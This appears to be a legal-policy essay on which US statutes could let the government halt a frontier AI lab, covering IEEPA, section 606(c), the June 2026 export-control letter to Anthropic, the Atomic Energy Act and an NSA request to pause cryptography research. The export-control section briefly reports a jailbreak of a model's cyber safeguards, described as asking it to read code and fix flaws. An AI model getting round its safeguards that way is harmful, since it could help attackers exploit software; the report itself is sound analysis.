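### What the tariff ruling changes

The February 2026 tariff ruling was a serious defeat for the president, but it bears less on halting a lab than one might expect. The Supreme Court held that IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation does not include the power to impose tariffs. Roberts reasoned that none of the statute's nine verbs refers to tariffs or duties, and that raising revenue is a different kind of power from those Congress listed. Gorsuch and Barrett joined his whole opinion. Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson joined the statutory reasoning but not his reliance on the major questions doctrine,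 and Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

The objection that defeated the tariffs wouldn't apply to a halt order, because "prohibit" is one of the nine verbs in IEEPA. The government had argued that tariffs fall somewhere between compelling a transaction and prohibiting it. The majority replied that tariffs are outside that range altogether, but a ban is clearly within it. Even Gorsuch, who voted against the tariffs, accepted that IEEPA allows greater restrictions than tariffs. The president's power to prohibit may still not cover a domestic training run, because the run may involve nothing foreign.

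One passage in the majority opinion makes that problem slightly worse. Roberts described the verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American lab with customers abroad is engaged in foreign commerce, but its training run would be hard to describe as foreign commerce. The Court wasn't deciding this question, however, and it declined to define the limits of even the power to regulate imports.

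Roberts also left some room for a halt made under a foreign agreement. He refused to relax the major questions doctrine for tariffs largely because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime, and he left open whether to relax it for other powers that touch on foreign affairs. A president carrying out an agreement with China could argue that ordering a halt was one of those powers, though he would still need a statute that covered it.

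Like Truman's seizure of the steel mills, the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled, because the lower courts had paused their own decisions against them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). But the first tariffs lasted about a year, far longer than the seizure. A halt might not last as long under challenge, because the government can refund a tariff but can't restore a lab's lead over competitors.

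### Closing devices under section 606(c)

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, codified in *Title 47* of the United States Code, requires no foreign connection. A president who has proclaimed a war, a threat of war or another national emergency may shut down radio stations and certain electronic devices if he thinks it necessary for national security or defense. He may also have their equipment removed, or put them under a government department's control and compensate the owners. The devices must be able to emit electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

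A server arguably counts as a device of this kind because its processors' circuits switch billions of times a second and give off weak radio waves within that range. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could arguably cover most of the computers and data centers used for AI. A model that can plot a ship's course might count as a navigational aid, and it can help a ship thousands of miles away. If a court accepted both points, the president could shut down a data center, which would stop pretraining, smaller-scale research and internal use there at the same time.

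A court probably wouldn't accept them. Congress amended the section in 1951 to cover radio facilities that might help an enemy navigate, presumably meaning transmitters that aircraft could home in on. Nobody uses a server's stray emissions to navigate. If the section covered every device whose software can help with navigation, the president could switch off nearly every phone and laptop in the country, and the major questions doctrine would weigh heavily against that reading.

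Section 606(d) creates another difficulty. It deals separately with wire communication and applies only during a war or a threat of war. Congress added it in 1942, and a congressional report on the legislation describes the existing section 606(c) power as one over radio facilities. If section 606(c) let a president shut down any networked computer in any emergency, he could largely avoid the stricter condition on wire networks. He might try to use subsection (d) to cut a data center's connections, but proclaiming a threat of war would be a poor way to start negotiating with China.

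The Institute also found that no president has used section 606(c). This may be slightly too strong, because the United States Code lists an order on the control of radio stations issued three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, presumably under an earlier version of the section. Nobody appears to have used the section against a computer. Even if the courts allowed a president to do so, a company that disobeyed would ordinarily face a fine of at most $5,000, although the individuals responsible could go to prison for up to a year.

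## Export controls used against a domestic lab

No president is known to have used the Defense Production Act or IEEPA to make an American AI lab stop its work. The Commerce Department has come closer with export controls. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter restricting who could use the company's two newest models, and within hours no customer could use them. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced AI. This case is probably the best starting point for understanding what Washington can do to a lab without a new law.

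### Export licenses and is-informed letters

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license for exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations.

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company can export technology or source code without sending it abroad, by releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the company may need the same license as if it had mailed the designs to India. American citizens and lawful permanent residents don't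 count as foreign persons.

BIS can impose a new license requirement by publishing a rule, but inviting and considering comments takes time. An is-informed letter is much quicker because BIS privately tells one company in writing that it needs a license for certain exports, and the requirement applies at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has fairly regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it issued a broader public restriction. Until June 2026, it had never used one to control access to an AI model.

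### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse, and anyone could use it. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work.

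The letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* adds that the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or ending it.

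Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans. It disagreed with the order but obeyed it. The company was in a poor position to refuse because it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier.

Both sides agree that a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, prompted the letter, but they disagree about how serious it was. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found the jailbreak for Fable.

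An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when this failed. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

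Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much more ordinary technique, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws it had seen Fable find this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. On June 30, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

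Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is better supported than the government's, mainly because the company published details and the government published almost none. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Still, the test results are Anthropic's own, and the company did not respond in either post to the claim that it had turned down an earlier request to pause. If that claim is true, Anthropic complied only once it was ordered to, which suggests that the government needed legal authority, or at least the appearance of it.

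The administration may have had other motives. It was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and Commerce then lifted the order in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick lifted the controls on Mythos for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable remained restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the license requirement for both models in a letter that Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos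 5* (2026) quotes. Fable returned to the public the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with computing power for the government's testing.

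### What stopped and what continued

The order affected the main activities of a lab very differently.

| Activity | June 12 to June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|
| New large training runs | The order did not cover them |
| Smaller-scale research | Some continued, including the training of the new classifier |
| Internal use by US citizens and permanent residents | The order allowed it |
| Internal use by foreign staff | The order barred Mythos until June 26 and Fable until June 30 |
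| Public access | Both models went offline worldwide, though approved Mythos users could return from June 26; other Claude models stayed available |
| Transfer of weights abroad | Anthropic needed a license |

This therefore halted the public release of two models for 18 days. American staff could keep using both, and some presumably did, because Anthropic had to test the new classifier against the jailbreak. A rival worried about AI speeding up AI research would have gained very little from the halt.

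Commerce could probably slow research more by sending a letter that covers a model still in training, which would keep foreign researchers away from its weights. Rozenshtein argues that such restrictions would make it very difficult for American labs to keep the foreign talent they depend on. He also points out that a ban on foreign staff might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. But export law probably could not stop a lab that trains a model inside the United States with American staff and keeps the weights there, because that lab exports nothing.

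Even American customers' loss of access was a side effect. If labs start checking passports, they could comply with the same letter and keep those customers.

After June 2026, Washington can't credibly tell a rival that it has no way to take an American model off the market for a few weeks. It could still say that it has no way to stop a training run, and the Anthropic case would not contradict that.

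### Whether the order was legal

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS tell a company it needs a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching foreign military intelligence.

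To justify the whole order, the government would have to establish three premises:

- A model is an item that the export rules control.
- Using a model remotely counts as a release of it.
- Rules about military intelligence can support a ban on every foreign national.

The government can defend the claim about controlled items fairly well if the items are model weights. The Act defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of a product, and Rozenshtein thinks weights fit that definition most clearly. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended export controls to weights, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

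But Lutnick's letter named the models themselves, which Mayer Brown says Commerce had never treated as controlled technology. The letter also did not identify any controlled product that Fable or Mythos was necessary for. The government could perhaps cite cyberattack software as such a product. It could also note that the regulations list "models" as a form of technology, but that word dates from 1996 or earlier and was not written with AI models like Claude in mind.

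Anthropic might have relied on an exception for published software, which the Harvard Law Review considers a plausible way to avoid the controls. The argument would be stronger for Fable than for Mythos, because only a few partners had ever used Mythos. The government could reply that even Fable's users had never received a copy of the model.

The claim about remote use is much weaker. Under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either in speech or writing. A Fable customer types a question and reads the answer, without ever seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals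 nothing.

The rules for ordinary software also suggest that a company doesn't make a deemed export by letting a foreign employee use a model through an app. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and people can read, but expressly excludes object code, which computers run and people generally can't read. A company can therefore let a foreign employee run a finished program without making a deemed export, and using a model through an app looks a lot like running a finished program.

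The Harvard Law Review says that access to the weights is probably a release of technology. One could argue, though the Review does not, that weights resemble object code, since they are numbers that a computer runs and nobody reads. Anthropic's foreign staff might then not have needed a license to handle them.

BIS has also long treated cloud software as outside its rules. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that letting a customer use software remotely, without handing over technology or source code, is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreign remote access to controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already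 had that power.

The government could reply that the old opinions concerned ordinary business software, and that Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. It would probably also point to distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs extract its models' capabilities this way. If someone can reproduce much of what a model does from enough of its answers, giving them access to those answers starts to look like giving them access to the technology.

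The Harvard Law Review responds that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, though with difficulty, yet the rules exclude object code. This seems right as a reading of the existing rules, but it is less convincing as a reason to keep them, because a rival lab may gain far more from distilling a frontier model than from reverse-engineering an ordinary program.

Alternatively, Rozenshtein suggests that an answer explaining how to build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology, which the lab plainly releases to whoever asked for it. This avoids the argument about what users can see of the model. However, it would justify controls only on dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole. To defend a total ban, the government would need to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers, a factual point the two sides disputed.

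If a court rejected the claim about remote use, most of the order would be invalid. Commerce could still control the weights, and perhaps foreign employees' access to them, but Anthropic could have kept both models on sale.

The military intelligence rule covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus the countries in two other restricted groups, according to PocketLaw's *Section 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. Lutnick also applied it to Canadians and Germans. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person worldwide.

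The government's best answer is that the rule covers the risk of diversion, where an item passes through innocent hands to a forbidden user. A Russian intelligence officer could open an account while posing as a Canadian, and Anthropic had no reliable way to notice, so a ban limited to Russians would have achieved little. But the same officer could pose as an American, so the argument also supports cutting off Americans, which an export rule can't openly do.

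Section 4817 is not limited to particular countries in this way, but it imposes procedural requirements. Four members of Congress wrote in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) that it requires an interagency and public notice process before the department identifies an emerging technology. Lutnick seems to have combined the speed of an is-informed letter, which comes from the other provision, with the worldwide scope of Section 4817. A judge might not allow this.

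The order looks vulnerable, especially as it applied to ordinary users. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the letter, before its text was public. The later analyses, which were based on the text, are more doubtful.

### Congress and the courts

The congressional letter, dated June 18, came from two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. They asked Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other public models had the same capability, and who would decide when the public could use the models again.

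Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. Kessler may be right about is-informed letters in general, but that doesn't settle whether section 4817 required more.

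A member asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler also denied that the order had resulted from a phone call, saying it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for assessing models. Yet Anthropic says researchers from the center tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if officials feared what Mythos could do in the rare cases where safeguards failed, but Kessler did not give that explanation.

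The hearing also offers evidence about practical capacity, since BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. The June order needed hardly any enforcement, because Anthropic switched off its own models and outsiders could see at once that they were gone. A secret training run would be much harder to check.

The only publicly known lawsuit to challenge the order directly came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which had built its legal-technology platform on Fable and had employees in Canada. Legion sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

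Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Legion's lawyer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the suit was really about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question no court answered.

The same thing could easily happen again. If the department lifts each order within a few weeks, it can keep using a power it may not have without facing a final court ruling. A year-long order would give judges plenty of time to rule. So export controls are more dependable for a short halt than for a long one, and a rival should put less trust in a promise of a long halt that relies on them.

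### Approval without a license

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to promise the opposite approach. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The developers and the government would choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their cyber abilities.

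Under Section 3(c) of the executive order, nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing requirement for new AI models. This disclaimer applies only to its own section, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. So although Lutnick's action against Anthropic looks inconsistent with the disclaimer, Commerce could argue that its letter rested on the Export Control Reform Act and had nothing to do with the voluntary framework.

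OpenAI released the next major model, GPT-5.6, on June 26, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said the government had requested the limited release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change of plan "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government had delayed the broad launch for about 12 days without issuing an order.

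The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that requests like this are voluntary in name only, because every lab has seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion on the day OpenAI announced its limited launch. In a statement quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI called that launch a short-term step and "the strongest path to broader availability", but Altman said the company had been planning an open launch. Kessler did little to dispel the impression of a threat when asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. He replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

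This informal system is quick and avoids litigation, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge. But a lab can refuse, and the government would then have to rely on an is-informed letter, despite the legal doubts about using one.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration completed the framework in early August and presented it to companies, which agreed to it. The administration has not published the text. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for another *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, although The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported the next day that the administration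 was considering adding them.

During the 30-day review, the lab would reportedly keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. For a halt, this matters more than the other reported details because it would restrict internal use, which the June order left almost untouched for American staff. The review would also last longer than the 14 days for which Anthropic has promised to keep a new frontier model out of its capabilities research. But officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release, and by then a lab may already have used a model in its own research for weeks. It is also unclear how strict the limits on staff would be.

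An official explained the secrecy by telling The Next Web that the government would not "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. Representative Lori Trahan criticized the decision, and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request for the text. As of mid-October, the framework was still unpublished, and it was unclear whether it prevented labs from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Beijing could see that GPT-5.6 reached the public late, but it has no published rule for predicting whether Washington will hold back the next model, or for how long.

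## The Atomic Energy Act and information that is secret from creation

Export controls do little to restrict a lab that trains a model in the United States with American staff. Congress regulated nuclear technology much more strictly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 Act that replaced it, gave the federal government control over nuclear knowledge and plants, including those in private hands. Some researchers see the Act as a template for AI.

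The Act limits what people may disclose about nuclear weapons and nuclear energy, and it separately limits who may hold nuclear material and run nuclear plants. Halting AI labs would require something like the limits on material and plants, because a company barred from disclosing its work can still continue it in private.

### Restricted Data

The 1946 Act created a category of information called Restricted Data. The present definition, which appears on the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page, covers all data concerning:

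- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Information leaves the category only if the government declassifies it or moves it to another one.

Ordinary information becomes classified when an official decides that it should be, but Restricted Data needs no such decision. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that anything within the definition is "born classified", meaning that it is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, even if the government doesn't own or control it. So a physicist who works out a new nuclear weapon design at home, with her own money and no security clearance, has created Restricted Data and may not be free to show it to a friend.

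Senator Brien McMahon's narrower first draft, in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. According to Quist, lawmakers found it difficult to draw a line between the two. News of Soviet spying in early 1946 also made them want more secrecy, and the final Act covered nearly everything.

Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. Someone who only has "reason to believe" the data will be used for either purpose faces up to ten years. Another section, *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, makes it a crime for present and former federal employees, contractors and licensees to knowingly pass the data to an unauthorized person, whatever they expect that person to do with it.

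The government can also act before anyone discloses anything. Under the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings*, the Attorney General may ask a court to forbid a violation if the responsible agency judges that someone is "about to engage" in one. This power covers violations of any part of the Act, so the Attorney General could use it against an unlicensed reactor as well as an unauthorized article.

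### Control of material and plants

In 1946, Congress gave the government ownership of all the country's fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and of nearly all the plants that produced it. Companies such as General Electric ran some of those plants, but only as contractors. The 1954 Act let private firms build and run their own reactors under license, but the government still owned the fuel until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has issued the licenses since 1975, and running a reactor without one is illegal.

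The Act's statement of purposes lists control of information and control of material as separate programs. One stated reason for controlling material is to assure the government's "ability to enter into and enforce agreements with nations" on nuclear materials and weapons. Congress therefore took power over private nuclear firms partly so that the United States could comply with arms agreements, but it has given the president no comparable power over AI labs.

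Licensing makes a halt legally simple. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed shut for about two years. The Commission did not need to reinterpret an old statute, because the company could run its reactors only with the Commission's permission.

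The Act also lets the Commission stop plants on security grounds. If Congress declares a war or a national emergency, the Commission may suspend any license and take back nuclear material. A president can't trigger this power alone, though he can trigger those in IEEPA.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The main test of the Act's secrecy rules was *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had figured out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works from encyclopedias, textbooks, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article, which was meant to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. In March 1979, the government asked a federal judge, Robert Warren, to block publication.

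Government lawyers argued that parts of the article were Restricted Data even if Morland had used only public sources, and that printing them would help other countries build the bomb. The magazine replied that the information was already public, or that any competent physicist could work it out. It also argued that the ban on "communicating" Restricted Data was too vague to apply to the press, and that the order would be a prior restraint, which American courts presume unconstitutional. Physicists gave evidence for both sides.

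Warren granted the injunction. He didn't think a hobbyist could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner, and he considered wrongly allowing publication much worse than delaying it. He also distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Those documents were about the past, and no statute had authorized an injunction against printing them, as the Atomic Energy Act did for the article.

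The government's position weakened over the following months. A researcher found reports containing similar information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified at least one of them by mistake. The magazine appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments on September 13. Three days later, a small newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had pieced together much of the same material. The government abandoned the case the next day because the information was no longer secret, and the appeals court dismissed the appeal without deciding it.

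The result supports both sides a little. The government obtained an order quickly, and it held for six months, about as long as a short AI halt might need to last. But no higher court has decided whether information that a private person derives from public sources can be secret from creation. The order bound only one magazine and became pointless once somebody else worked out the same information. Frontier labs are so close in capability that an order silencing one of them could fail in the same way.

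### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a milder law that can apply to any technology, including AI. The patent office shows defense agencies the applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that disclosing an invention would be harmful, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts for up to a year, and the office can keep renewing it at the agency's request. Inventors can claim compensation if they obey the order and can go to prison for up to two years if they don't. In recent years, more than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time, some on inventions that received no government money.

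Under this law, an invention becomes secret only when an official issues an order, and officials usually learn of inventions through patent applications. A lab that treats a new training method as a trade secret may never apply for a patent. An inventor who receives an order can generally keep using the invention as long as he doesn't disclose it, so a lab could still train models with the method.

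### Whether the existing Act covers an AI model

The Institute for Law & AI placed the Atomic Energy Act seventh among the eleven groups of authorities it surveyed, and thought the government was somewhat unlikely to use it to license AI. Under the approach it described, the Energy Department would issue a rule declaring that models that fail certain safety criteria are likely capable of producing Restricted Data. Labs would then need permits under the department's existing system for access to such data, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction against a lab that went ahead without one.

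A model could plausibly produce Restricted Data. Morland did it with library books, and a strong model has been trained on far more physics than he had read. The labs take the risk seriously. In 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for the weapons stockpile, announced a classifier that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons.

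The government would have more trouble showing that the Act covers the model itself than that it covers a particular answer. The offense applies to any document, instrument or information "involving or incorporating Restricted Data". The list also includes "model", though Congress was surely thinking of physical models. If the training data contained weapon designs, the weights might be said to incorporate them. The argument is much weaker if the model can only derive a design when somebody asks, because a good physicist could do that too.

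The lab must also have the required state of mind. The Institute doubts that the government could prove in advance that a lab had "reason to believe" its model would be used to harm the United States or help a foreign state. The offense for contractors avoids this difficulty and might apply to a lab with federal contracts. But the government would still have to show that the lab knowingly communicated Restricted Data, and the lab may not have known what its model told a particular customer.

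Even if a court accepted all of this, the Act's offenses mostly concern disclosure, and training a model discloses nothing to anyone outside the lab. The permit rule might keep staff without clearances away from a finished model, but requiring a permit to start training because the model might eventually contain secret information would stretch the rule. A lab could also remove nuclear information from the training data, or block the dangerous answers, and continue as before.

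The Act might support an order against releasing a model that gives nuclear weapon designs to anyone who asks, but it would give a government almost no legal basis for stopping pretraining for a year.

### A new law for weights and training methods

Congress could model a new AI law on the Atomic Energy Act. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) offers the Act as a precedent for classifying sensitive AI research, including research done outside government. The case for such a law depends a lot on whether it covers model weights or methods.

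Weights are easier to target, because a statute could make the weights of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing secret from creation, and a lab would know at once whether it was covered. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, although it probably does protect the algorithms behind them. Companies that sell access to their models already keep the weights secret, so little would change for them except stricter rules about which employees could handle the weights. The law would matter much more to companies that publish their weights. It could stop them from publishing new ones, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

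Training methods would be much harder to make secret, for several reasons:

- General-purpose use. Few people outside government and the nuclear industry need to know how to enrich uranium. Universities, hospitals and ordinary software companies use many of the same training methods as frontier labs. McMahon's problem of separating basic science from sensitive technique would return, and covering nearly everything, as Congress did in 1946, would affect a large part of the economy.
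- Published research. When Congress passed the 1946 Act, most of the sensitive knowledge came from the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. AI researchers have published openly for decades, and Google researchers described the basic design of today's language models in a public paper in 2017. A secrecy law could cover only what labs have discovered since and kept to themselves.
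- Foreign staff. Access to Restricted Data requires a security clearance, which the government normally gives only to citizens. Many researchers at American labs would lose access to their own work.
- The Constitution. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the classification of AI research as a prior restraint that the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

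The more basic objection is that secrecy doesn't stop research. The Manhattan Project operated under the strictest secrecy rules the United States had yet imposed, and it produced a bomb about three years after the Army took charge. Quist says the project's policy of telling people only what they needed for their jobs caused a significant delay in at least one instance. A similar policy might slow an AI lab somewhat, but it would also make the lab much harder for a foreign government to observe. If the United States classified its AI research, the Chinese government would probably see this as preparation for a race.

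The Act's rules on nuclear material and plants are a better template. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. They also suggest learning from reactor licensing, in which a company needs permission first to build a reactor and then to operate it. For AI, this could mean one permit to begin a large training run and another to use or release the model.

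Supporters can reply to most of the objections above by pointing out that large training runs, like enrichment plants, are few, expensive and hard to hide. Licensing the largest runs would affect only a handful of companies. Those runs would need permission whether or not their methods were secret, so it wouldn't matter that the science was already public. Foreign staff could keep their jobs, and universities could keep publishing.

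I find no reason in the nuclear precedent to think this would be unlawful in principle, but the comparison has limits.

Enriched uranium has few uses, but a data center full of chips can train a new model one week and serve customers the next. Unlike plutonium, a model's weights can also be copied easily by anyone who obtains them, so the government would have to refuse permission before training began. A license for large training runs would also miss the smaller-scale research between them. This gap seems serious because Lifland estimates that delaying pretraining achieves little while research continues.

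### The request to pause cryptography research

In the fall of 2026, the US government apparently persuaded several labs to stop a line of research without issuing a public order. According to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report in Geo News, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications. Two anonymous sources said that Google's work had stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

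VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the labs alarmed the agency when they told officials that their work on the mathematics behind encryption was progressing much faster than expected. The labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei confirms that the administration asked for a pause but says it is unclear whether every lab agreed.

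The companies have not settled the matter. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that they did not want to stop.

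If the Reuters account is right, the request stopped research inside the labs, whereas the June export order stopped only public release. That would make it harder for Washington to claim that its labs ignore requests to hold back research. But cryptography is a narrow subject, and a lab can give it up while training ever stronger models. OpenAI's Altman called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government's interest in it is so strong. He might be much less willing to accept a request to stop pretraining.

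In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in the United States, Britain and France not to publish research on nuclear fission. Quist reports that this attempt failed, mainly because of poor communication with the leading French team, and partly because the Americans did not all agree. By June 1940, American physicists had set up a committee to review papers before publication, and journals cooperated. One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite's properties incorrectly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The Americans withheld only their papers and continued the experiments.

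The NSA had less success with academic cryptographers around 1980. In 1977, one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that publishing cryptography papers could break arms-export rules. The next year, the patent office placed secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. It lifted both after public protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981, a study group recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, though Davida, who was a member, dissented. Some researchers did, but they could ignore the NSA's advice, and public research on cryptography continued to grow.

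The agency probably did better in 2026 than around 1980 because it had to persuade only a few companies, whose managers could tell the staff to stop. Those companies had also seen what happened to Anthropic in June. The researchers around 1980 were scattered across universities, and many needed little more than paper and a modest computer.

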